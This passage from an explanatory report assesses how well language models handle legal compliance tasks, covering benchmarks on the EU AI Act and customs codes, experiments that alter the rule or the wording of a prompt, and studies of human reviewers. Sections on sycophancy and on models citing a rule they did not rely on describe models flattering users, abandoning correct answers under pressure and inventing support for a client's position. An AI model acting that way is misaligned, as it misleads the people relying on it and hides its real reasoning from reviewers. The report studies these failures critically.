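Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who tended to rate compliance low and one who tended to rate it high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept everyone's ratings rather than drop annotators after seeing the results. The largest disagreement was over a credit-scoring system's risk management, which one expert rated 1 and two rated 5. The median is 5, so a model that answered 1 would receive the largest possible penalty even though one of the three experts gave the same rating.

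Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.863 and the annotators' 0.651 are different statistics, so they do not show that the model is better than the lawyers. A median of three ratings is also steadier than any single rating, which makes it easier to match. A fairer test is whether a model's ratings are as close to the other annotators' as those of the person it would replace. Marino and colleagues ran this test on 60 excerpts with three annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have replaced any of the three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each have replaced two, and the other seven models could have replaced none.

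Even if raters agreed perfectly, the answer key could still be wrong. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), raters sorted the provisions of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into categories, and kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The paper points out that agreement among people with the same professional background measures the consistency of their interpretation, not its validity. This matters for a statute as new as the AI Act because there is hardly any case law to correct a reading that all the experts share.

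### What AIReg-Bench leaves out

Every system in AIReg-Bench is high-risk. The researchers chose uses that fall under Annex III and excluded systems covered by an exemption or a prohibition. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how well models judge whether the high-risk rules apply.

The documentation also discloses flaws unusually openly. The instructions for planting violations ruled out lies and missing details, so the flaw had to be in the system and evident from the text. SafeRoute's provider, for example, reports its own bias in percentages. Real providers may leave such information out, so the benchmark probably overstates how well the models would do on real documentation.

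All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published AIReg-Bench results for newer ones. A related grading task provides a little evidence about a newer model. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and five AI ethics experts rate 37 software requirements that another model had derived from the Act. On correctness and completeness, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the experts' majority every time. However, the experts found almost nothing to criticise, so a program that gave everything a high mark would have done the same. AIReg-Bench is a better test because its expert ratings are more varied. Of the 360 ratings, 141 were 1 or 2 and 111 were 5.

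### The 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge

More recent models took part in a contest that regenold, a German regulatory affairs company, held between May and August 2026. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) report the results in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*. All three list regenold as an affiliation, and the company paid for the whole study. It invited about 50 organisations, and five entered an assistant built for regulatory work. Entrants could choose to be anonymous after seeing their results, and two did.

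The assistants answered 110 open questions about the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus. One author wrote the answer key and another reviewed it. Each question has up to five criteria, and GPT-5.4 judged whether an answer met them. For comparison, the researchers ran three general systems: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with a basic retrieval setup that supplied five excerpts, and an undisclosed model from early 2025 with built-in search.

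The overall score is the geometric mean of eight scores, which cover correctness, citations, brevity, tone and speed, so a single weak score lowers it sharply. The overall figures in the table are calculated from the eight published scores for the first round.

| System | Overall | All criteria met, plain question | All criteria met, after pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 92% | 89.1% | 86.4% |
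| Ansvar AI | 87% | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 84% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 83% | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Antifragile AI | 76% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Undisclosed model with search | 71% | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| Anonymous company | 65% | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| Anonymous university lab | 61% | 62.7% | 61.8% |

Virgolin and colleagues conclude that purpose-built assistants can outperform general ones, and two of them did on the overall score. That advantage disappears on correctness alone. The top four systems were practically level on plain questions, since one question is worth 0.9 points, and GPT-5.5 with retrieval scored highest after pushback. Pharos Labs won overall mainly because its answers were shorter and it cited few irrelevant provisions. These qualities help a reviewer but do not make the verdict more likely to be right. The ranking could also slightly favour GPT-5.5,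 because the judge was another OpenAI model.

In the pushback round, each question followed a prepared conversation about the Act. After the assistant answered, a scripted user objected that the answer seemed incorrect and might contain hallucinations, then asked the question again. The objection was the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, and only the second answer counted.

The effect was smaller than the researchers had intended. GPT-5.5 with web search lost 4.3 points, but the undisclosed model gained 5.8 and the anonymous company's system gained 4.6. A system whose first answers are often poor may improve when told to think again because it gets another chance to answer. The test introduced the longer conversation and the objection together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

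The systems failed hard questions more often, perhaps because those questions had more criteria to meet rather than because the law was harder. Averaged over all systems and both rounds, answers missed at least one criterion on 16.6% of the easy questions, 15.8% of the medium ones and 30.8% of the hard ones. Hard questions had an average of 3.7 criteria, compared with 1.8 for easy ones. The systems missed almost the same share of individual criteria on hard questions (12.6%) as on easy ones (13.0%). Once the researchers controlled for the number of criteria, the link between difficulty and correctness was no longer statistically significant.

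### When "not necessarily" counts as wrong

The question that systems most often got wrong was whether an AI system that structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. This case is close to the duplicate remover discussed earlier. The answer key accepts only a clear no and explicitly fails "not necessarily". Eight systems each answered in two rounds, and the judge graded each answer three times. Of those 48 grades, 45 were fails. On a similar question, about a system that detects patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, 43 of 48 grades were fails for the same reason.

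The answer key has some merit. Deduplication is a textbook narrow procedural task, and a compliance officer who asks a short question has little use for a vague answer. A tool that only removes duplicates will usually be exempt.

As a reading of Article 6(3), though, "not necessarily" is better. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, and it is unclear from the question whether this one does. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) likewise describes Annex III systems as high-risk to begin with, and argues that classifying them requires assessing how probable significant harm is. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission rejects a separate risk assessment but still makes the exemption depend on facts missing from the question.

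The flat no is even harder to defend for the question about patterns. That exemption has a further condition about human review, and in the Commission's example, software that checks hiring decisions loses the exemption because it also profiles the recruiters. A provider of that software who relied on the answer key would get a false negative. The draft guidelines came out after the benchmark's cut-off date of 1 May, but the profiling rule was in the Act from the start and appears in the conversation that Virgolin and colleagues wrote for the pushback round.

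The researchers acknowledge that these two failures "may partly reflect the annotator's preference". Pharos Labs failed 12 of the 110 plain questions, including these two, so the effect on the scores is modest. A better criterion would have accepted "no, provided that it does not profile anyone", which gives the user a default answer and the fact to check.

Hedging is not always the better answer. Another question concerns a company that uses a powerful language model to estimate whether customers' payment confirmations have arrived by email. GPT-5.5 with retrieval answered that this would not normally be high-risk unless it fell within a high-risk category. The judge marked the answer wrong, which was reasonable because the caveat is circular and nothing in the description suggests an Annex III use. In the deduplication question, by contrast, the missing fact could change the category.

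Virgolin and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. This is good evidence that the judge, GPT-5.4, applied the criteria as written. The check could not reveal a bad criterion, because the judge was instructed never to question the criteria.

### Choosing a risk category

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to self-classification. It contains 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each giving the system's intended use, type, input data and field of activity. The model has to classify each system as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk.

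The researchers tried it on one setup, a medium-sized model from the French company Mistral that was given passages retrieved from the Act. In the results below, precision is the share of the systems the model assigned to a category that actually belonged there. Recall is the share of the systems belonging to a category that the model correctly assigned to it.

| Category | Systems | Precision | Recall |
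|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

A recall of 0.88 means that the model missed about ten of the 86 high-risk systems. It did far worse on minimal-risk systems, putting about 70 of the 99 in a more serious category. These false positives are the opposite of o3 mini's errors in AIReg-Bench. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it included an instruction to consider privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties, and almost any system has some possible harms. Classification under Article 6 instead depends mainly on the system's intended purpose and the kind of task it performs.

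This benchmark's labels are weaker than those in the other two. Davvetas and colleagues wrote flowcharts based on the Act, turned them into a prompt for each category and had an open model from OpenAI generate the descriptions. A description counts as high-risk because it came from the high-risk prompt, and no legal expert has validated the labels. The researchers mention a system that manipulates social media to influence voting and could be either high-risk or prohibited. Their limited-risk category is based partly on Article 10, although that article sets requirements for high-risk systems.

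Some descriptions also reveal the correct label. One prohibited system has the type "Subconscious influence engine" and nudges shoppers "without their conscious awareness". A firm is unlikely to describe its own product to a compliance tool in those terms. Accuracy on these clear cases is weak evidence of accuracy on borderline ones. The benchmark has no separate label for a system that falls within Annex III but qualifies for an exemption.

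A newer system splits the job between a model and a fixed program. In the tool that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reads a product's documentation and proposes facts, each backed by a quotation. A person can correct the facts, and a script then works out the risk level. The researchers ran it on two open-source products and asked the five ethics experts for their own view:

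- **A tool that ranks CVs for hiring.** The script returned high-risk, and all five experts agreed.
- **A tool that outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics.** The script returned high-risk, under the heading of biometric categorisation. Three experts agreed, one thought the system prohibited, and one could not tell.

A majority of the experts accepted all 15 facts the model proposed. So on the medical tool they largely agreed about the facts but still disagreed about the category, and two of them commented that the documentation did not support the biometric rule. Two products are far too few to calculate an accuracy rate, and the experts were not lawyers. A model may also have little information to work with. Of the 44 facts the script can use, the documentation left 38 unknown for one product and 39 for the other.

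People who classify systems without a model have some of the same problems. According to *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), practitioners applying the Act's categories found it hard to say what "the system" was when a product was unfinished or had several uses. When unsure about a step, they sometimes continued with an answer that might be wrong. The paper recommends an official catalogue of classified examples, which would also give benchmark designers a more authoritative answer key.

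### Customs codes

Customs law already has something like that catalogue. US importers can ask the customs authority for a binding ruling on a product's tariff code, and the authority publishes its rulings. Most countries share the first six digits of the code and add their own.

Under the rules, a product often plausibly fits more than one category. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thin filament made of polylactic acid, a plastic. Classifying it by material leads to subheading 3907.70, but the notes to that chapter put form before material, so the filament belongs under heading 39.16, for plastic monofilaments. A model that identifies the material correctly but overlooks the note will give the wrong code in a confident, well-reasoned answer.

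In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) tested models on 200 US customs rulings. GPT-5 got all ten digits of the tariff code right in 25% of cases and the first six in 55.5%. A smaller open model that they trained on about 18,000 other rulings reached 40% and 57.5%. Both work for Flexify.AI, which offers a tariff classification tool. Importers tend to request rulings on doubtful products, so the cases are probably harder than average.

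Everyday products gave similar results. For Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *HSCodeComp*, customs specialists assigned codes to 632 items from a large shopping platform, with two experts on each item and a senior one to settle disagreements. The best system was GPT-5 with search tools and product photographs:

| Digits correct | Best system |
|---|---|
| First 2 | 82.1% |
| First 4 | 72.1% |
| First 6 | 62.4% |
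| First 8 | 52.4% |
| All 10 | 46.8% |

Yang and colleagues put the score of experienced human experts at 95%. The same system's score fell to 43.8% when it was given the experts' written rules for applying the tariff. Newer models may do better.

The human figure may be too high, because the answer key is disputed. Zhang and colleagues, whose team includes Chinese customs staff, built a system that follows a fixed sequence of steps and matched the key on 64.2% of the same products at six digits. They reviewed all 226 mismatches and concluded that a fair number of the key's codes may break the tariff's general rules. They had an interest in that conclusion and call it preliminary. In support of the key, another expert relabelled a tenth of the products for Yang and colleagues and disagreed with only 2% of the codes. However, that check covered only about 63 products, and the team that built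 the key ran it.

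## Experiments that change the rule, the wording or the questioner

A model can reach the right verdict without using the rule. Suppose a prompt contains an article of data protection law and a story about a company that lost its customers' records and hid the loss for a year. Almost anyone would answer "non-compliant" without reading the article. The answer would count as correct on a benchmark, but a firm couldn't infer from it how the model would do on a case that depends on the article's exact words.

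Researchers change one part of the prompt and hold the rest fixed to find out what a verdict depends on. If they reverse the rule and the verdict stays the same, the model was probably relying on something other than the rule. If they change only the phrasing of the question, or reveal which answer the questioner wants, the verdict should not change.

### Deleting, swapping and reversing the rule

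In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether compliance verdicts depend on the rule in the prompt. They took 3,946 cases from a public dataset whose labels come from enforcement texts. The cases cover 20 domains, including the EU AI Act, data protection, money laundering and the content policies of platforms such as Reddit. Each prompt gave a rule and a scenario and asked for a one-word answer, "Compliant" or "Non-compliant".

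The researchers then altered the rule and left the scenario alone. They deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another domain, or reversed it by turning "must" and "shall" into "must not" and "shall not". Each altered prompt gets a score:

s = 1 if the verdict differs from the verdict under the real rule, and 0 if it is the same

Rule sensitivity is the average of s over the cases and alterations. In an invented example, a rule requires a company to report a data breach within 72 hours, and the company reports one after ten days.

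| Rule in the prompt | Verdict | s |
|---|---|---|
| Real rule | Non-compliant | |
| Deleted | Non-compliant | 0 |
| Swapped for a rule on school discrimination | Compliant | 1 |
| Reversed: must not report within 72 hours | Non-compliant | 0 |

The rule sensitivity for this case is (0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.33. The last verdict is the most suspicious, because a company that waited ten days has obeyed the reversed rule. The measure counts only whether verdicts change, not whether the changed verdicts are legally correct.

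Five open models took the test:

| Model | Accuracy, real rule | Accuracy, rule deleted | Sensitivity to deletion | Sensitivity to swap | Sensitivity to reversal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 0.052 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.094 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 90.3% | 91.6% | 0.076 | 0.103 | 0.065 | 0.089 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
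| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.013 |

The four general-purpose models got 90% to 92% of the cases right, yet fewer than 10% of their verdicts changed when the rule did. Llama Guard is a safety filter that sorts text into 14 fixed categories of harmful content. The researchers put the legal rule where those categories normally go, and the filter classified almost everything as compliant. This result is a reason not to use a content filter for legal work, but it is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

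### Cases that reveal their own answer

The models' accuracy without the rule explains much of this result. Two of them did slightly better when the rule was deleted, so the scenarios must contain strong clues to their own labels. High accuracy also limits how many verdicts deletion could change, because a yes-or-no verdict can change only if it is wrong either with the rule or without it. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 8.1% of cases with the rule and 8.6% without it, so deletion could have changed at most 16.7% of its verdicts.

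For the same reason, the comparison with chance is less impressive than it looks. Sadhu and colleagues calculate that about half of a general model's verdicts would change if the answers before and after were unrelated. But both answers concern the same scenario, so we should expect them to be related.

Reversing the rule is a harder test, because a model that applied the text literally would have to change many of its verdicts. The four general models changed only 6% to 13.5% of theirs. But only about a quarter of the cases have a rule containing "must" or "shall", and a model, like a careful lawyer, might treat "must not report a breach" as a misprint.

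The researchers also looked separately at the cases where deleting the rule had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Each general model had between 94 and 187 of these, or 2% to 5% of the total. In these cases, sensitivity to a swapped rule rose to between 0.73 and 0.78 for the general models and to 1.00 for Llama Guard, so the models do not ignore rules entirely.

Part of that rise comes from how the cases were selected, though. A swap removes the right rule, as deletion does, so a model that went wrong without the rule will probably go wrong with an irrelevant one. Given how often each general model gave each answer on these cases, chance alone would produce a sensitivity of 0.67 to 0.72. Only Llama-3.1-8B was clearly above its chance level, and Llama Guard's chance level was also 1.00. Reversing the rule changed just 33% to 52% of the general models' verdicts in this group, on samples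 of 31 to 53 cases.

A more serious limitation is that the standard prompt cut every rule off after 300 characters. The first 300 characters of Article 6(3) of the AI Act, for example, end before any of its four conditions. Where the decisive clause came later, the prompt left it out, so changing that clause could not have affected the verdict. The models also had to answer in one word, without writing out any reasoning. All five models date from 2024 and none is a frontier model, so the study's percentages should not be applied to the systems a firm would buy in late 2026.

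Sadhu and colleagues gave models the full text of the rule and had them copy out the relevant clause before answering. No model improved significantly, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on the cases where Llama-3.3-70B's verdict had never changed. Models already got most of those cases right, so there was little accuracy to gain, but the result does not support the idea that quoting a clause makes a verdict safer.

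Rule sensitivity also depends heavily on the cases. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.081 on the main dataset and 0.318 on ContractNLI, which asks whether a confidentiality agreement contains a particular obligation. Its accuracy on ContractNLI was 78.6%. The contract alone can't reveal the answer in the same way, because the answer depends on which obligation the question is about. On a selection from LegalBench that included SARA's yes-or-no tax cases, sensitivity was 0.255, but accuracy was no better than guessing. To learn how much its own tool relies on the rule, a firm would have to run the test on its own files, which takes little work because the test needs no answer key.

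### Naming a rule without depending on it

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), from the same laboratory, tested whether a model's written explanation shows a reviewer which rule the model relied on. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, they had seven open models reason step by step and name the governing authority before giving a verdict. They then kept the facts the same but asked about a different authority, such as the European Convention on Human Rights' ban on torture instead of its right to private life.

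The right authority appeared in 67% to 100% of the answers, depending on the model and dataset, but the verdicts followed that authority much less reliably. In the human rights cases, the first swap tested changed 31% to 59% of the verdicts from models with up to 14 billion parameters. Rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts from the five models tested this way, so the swap had an effect beyond ordinary instability.

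The same facts may violate neither article, so an unchanged verdict is not always an error. The clearest evidence comes from cases where the two correct answers differ, because a model that follows the authority must then change its verdict. ContractNLI had twelve such cases per model, and the verdict changed in 50% to 67% of them. Twelve cases is a very small sample, but a miss rate of a third to a half across six models is hard to attribute to chance. A correct citation in a compliance file is therefore weak evidence that the cited article determined the verdict.

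### Trusting the wrong text

Other experiments found that models relied too much on the text they were given. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) used a model to help write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% when given the two acts. When the researchers altered dates, scope or other details in the acts to point to a wrong answer, its score fell to 14.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The prompt had explicitly allowed the model to discount misleading material.

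It is debatable whether this is a failure, because Molfetta and colleagues scored the model against the original law, and a model that is supposed to apply the text in the prompt should follow a changed date. Either way, the result conflicts with the simple claim that models ignore the rule. The most likely explanation is that models rely on the scenario when it suggests an answer and on the legal text when it does not. If so, an out-of-date statute in a firm's database could do the most damage on technical questions about validity and dates, where the facts don't suggest the right answer.

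Newer models also have trouble choosing between two genuine versions of a law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese civil judgments issued after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Courts still had to apply the old statutes to many events that predated the code. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the facts and named the provisions that applied. Answers earned credit only for naming the right provision in the right version. All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new code governed and below 0.25 when the old law did.

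The models mostly had the necessary knowledge. In separate quizzes, they matched provisions to the right version at least 88% of the time and answered more than 80% of questions about the transition rules correctly. Adding a hint about the timing of the law, with the case unchanged, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from under 0.15 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from under 0.03 to about 0.1. This is the best evidence from recent frontier models that a model can know a rule and still fail to apply it, though it concerns one legal system and one kind of mistake. A firm runs the same risk if it asks a model whether its conduct last year was lawful and the statute has since changed.

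### Rewording the question

The question itself can also affect the verdict. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting from the bench* because some US judges had consulted chatbots about the ordinary meaning of legal terms. One case depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy.

The researchers used 138 insurance scenarios and asked about each in nine ways. Some versions made only a tiny change, such as "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Others had the model agree or disagree with a statement that the person was covered, or that the person was not covered. Since the facts and the policy stayed the same, all nine versions should have led to the same conclusion.

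Across 15 models and 138 scenarios, the model reached the same conclusion under every wording in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations. That figure exaggerates the problem for a practical user, because some wordings, such as asking whether someone disagrees that John is not covered, confuse people too. The four most disruptive wordings produced about two thirds of the minority answers. But even without those four, the answers were unanimous for only a third of the combinations.

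The choice of models matters more. Most were small, and several had no training in following instructions. Three gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios under the plainest wording. GPT-4, the strongest, was consistent across at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 scenarios, or about half. Purushothama and colleagues also report a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who found GPT-5 fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, though its answers still did not closely match people's judgments. Better models therefore seem less sensitive to wording, so the figure of 9 in 2,070 is not a reliable estimate for current ones.

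Where the weakness remains, a user can reword a question until the model gives the desired answer, which the researchers call "prompt shopping". A provider could ask whether its tool is exempt, then whether it is high-risk, then whether it merely performs a preparatory task, and file only the answer it likes. The file would not show that the provider had asked more than once.

### Asking the same question again

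A model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured how often this happens on difficult cases. The researchers took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented, and had OpenAI's o1 summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, with the names changed. Three other models then chose the winner, 20 times per question. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero.

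A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The standard is strict, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 a disproportionate share of the unstable questions had only one or two differing answers. The o1 model, whose temperature users could not lower, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received.

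A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. This is a problem for human review, because a reviewer who sees only one answer will find a competent argument and no sign that another run might have reached the opposite conclusion.

Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on nearly nine in ten questions but agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time. Agreement with the court is a hard test, because these cases divided the judges. Most compliance questions are easier, and all the models tested are from 2024, so the rates of inconsistency and error are probably too high for routine classification today. They are more relevant to borderline questions, such as whether a tool "materially influences" a decision.

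### When the questioner wants a particular answer

Firms seldom ask neutral questions about their own products. A question like "Can you confirm that our CV tool is exempt?" shows which answer the firm wants. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with the user's views sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. They traced it partly to training on human ratings, because people tend to prefer responses that match their views.

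In a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues, cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), models from seven families agreed with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average when users stated it as their belief. Rates for individual families ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. The experiment was not specifically about legal advice. Legal classification has elements of both opinion and objective fact, and according to other work cited in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), sycophancy is stronger on matters of opinion than on questions with an objective answer.

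In the same paper's mathematical model, sycophancy can arise when users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. This is a theoretical reason to expect sycophancy in compliance work, where a firm that expects an exemption may double-check only "high-risk" verdicts.

There is little direct evidence about law. *DLawBench* (2026), a test that uses simulated client consultations, found that models acting as lawyers can adopt the client's version of events as their premise, or invent support for a theory that favours the client. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* examined pressure without any new legal argument. One model that ranked second-safest on a standard robustness test withstood repeated pressure on fewer than 7% of items, and ordinary disagreement overturned most of its correct answers. In the EU AI Act challenge, a single scripted objection did far less harm,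 and some systems improved. Disagreeing with a model also gives it a different signal from stating an interest in the outcome.

Some evidence points the other way. When GPT-4o decided cases as a judge in *Judge AI* (2026), it followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy for a party. It behaved more formally than human judges, who were open to such influences. But a compliance assistant works for the firm that asks, whereas a judge is supposed to be neutral. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) points out that lawyers often have good reason to give a model a partisan role, and that the danger then is in which relevant facts the model includes or leaves out. It also notes that there is little research on this in law.

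A simple experiment would settle whether a model's errors in self-classification lean towards the category the firm prefers. Researchers would use the same facts about a product and the same legal text, and vary only the questioner: a provider hoping for an exemption, a rejected job applicant, an inspector, or nobody in particular. There seems to be no published study of this kind on current models, so the bias is plausible but not established, and its size is unknown.

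## Experiments on people who check a model's legal work

The usual safeguard against these errors is a person who checks the model's verdict before the firm relies on it. That person can fail by accepting a wrong verdict or by overturning a right one. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, therefore measures both how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes reviewers catch incorrect output less often.

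An invented example illustrates why a firm needs to know both. Suppose a model classifies 100 products and gets 90 right. The reviewer catches half of the ten errors but also overturns 5% of the correct verdicts:

errors after review = (10 × 0.5) + (90 × 0.05) = 9.5

The review has removed almost no errors. If a better model gets 96 right, the same reviewer leaves (4 × 0.5) + (96 × 0.05) = 6.8 errors, more than the four the model made. A reviewer who improves a weaker model's work may therefore add errors to the work of a better one.

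Williams finds that studies of legal AI have measured how often particular tools fail, but not how easily people notice the failures. Experiments with human reviewers, mostly law students, provide some of the missing evidence.

### Law students working with AI

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six assignments, such as writing a client email and analysing a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal sources (Law Quadrangle, 2025). The figures below come from the paper's 2025 preprint, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). The first two rows compare each tool with working without AI.

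| Measure | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 3 | 11 |

The gains in quality came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, except that o1-preview made students more accurate when the task required them to concentrate on a single document. Accuracy matters most in a compliance file, because a well-organised memo can still be wrong about the product's category.

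The eleven hallucinations remained in work that the students were free to check before submitting. The count excludes any false statements the students found and removed. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and that both vendors gave the students free access to their tools.

The results were better than those of an earlier trial, in which GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

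A 2026 trial by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz looked more closely at what students do with a model's suggestions, partly to test whether early use of AI would weaken their later work. About 100 students summarised an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources, some of them using AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the students who used AI did 50% to 70% better on the summary, and also did better when everyone then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI. But students could consult their earlier summaries during the second task, as Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* explains, and the AI group's summaries were better.

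In the last step, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their own analysis with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. The students whose drafts got worse knew the problem well by then and could have rejected any change, so some evidently accepted advice that was worse than their own work.

### Checking debt cases against a statute

The experiment closest to a compliance judgment concerns debt collection in Los Angeles. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant a default judgment, which lets the creditor win without a contest. California law requires the court to check several facts first, such as the date of the last payment and the chain of companies that have owned the debt.

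In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links its explanation to highlighted passages in the case file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed twelve cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Only some had the assistant. For the answer key, three trained law students annotated each case independently, and the majority decided.

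With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and time per requirement fell by 25.9%. The table covers the five requirements that some cases failed.

| Requirement | Accuracy: student alone | Accuracy: student with AI | Accuracy: AI alone | Defects caught: student alone | Defects caught: student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 91% of 32 | 97% of 32 |
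| Balance owed | 86% | 95% | 94% | 79% of 14 | 86% of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 68% of 19 | 63% of 19 |
| Chain of ownership | 88% | 93% | 92% | 50% of 6 | 50% of 6 |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 61% of 18 | 94% of 18 |

Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer sound cases (false positives). When students rejected a case over the debtor's address, they were right 57% of the time with the assistant and 34% without it. The assistant clearly reduced missed defects (false negatives) on only one requirement, that the amount requested match the complaint. The percentages imply that students caught 17 of the 18 defects of this kind with the assistant and 11 without it. On the other four requirements, the difference was two cases or fewer.

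On six of the seven requirements in the full study, students with the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone, although this difference was not statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The students also accepted some wrong recommendations on issues that unaided students got right, but the accuracy gained from correct recommendations outweighed these losses. This is fairly good evidence that reviewers don't simply approve whatever a model proposes.

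The trial is weaker evidence that citations protect reviewers. Every student who saw a recommendation also saw its sources, so it cannot separate the effect of the sources from that of the recommendation.

Review without AI set a low standard. The court's attorneys have an average of about four minutes per case. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on these requirements, but the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment altogether. A firm whose compliance staff work at a similar pace may be overestimating how many errors they caught before it bought AI software.

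### A field experiment with judges

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested an assistant called JudgeGPT with 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts. One group received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a third received only the general course.

Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 6.3%, and the share of appealed cases fell slightly. Judges with specific training used the assistant four times as much as those with the general course. They also shifted from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify, to improving and summarising text.

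The experiment did not directly measure whether judges caught the assistant's errors. Appeals are a reasonable substitute in court, because the losing party has a reason to look for mistakes. When a firm classifies its own product, there is no losing party, so an error that would prompt an appeal in Lahore could go unnoticed in a compliance file for years.

### How often people follow wrong advice

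Experiments outside law measure over-reliance more directly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, where human judgment should be most useful. Showing people the model's two leading answers made them much more accurate when the model was right but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong. In those cases, people adopted an incorrect AI answer more than half the time.

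In research by Shaw and Nave, described in Lawyers Weekly's *Cognitive surrender*, participants overrode only 20% of wrong AI answers. Paying them for performance and telling them immediately whether each answer was right raised the figure to 42%. A compliance department could pay reviewers for performance but couldn't give them the same feedback, because nobody can tell them immediately whether a classification was correct.

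In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition and did not blindly trust the rest. This selectivity protects against bad advice only when the reviewer's intuition is sound.

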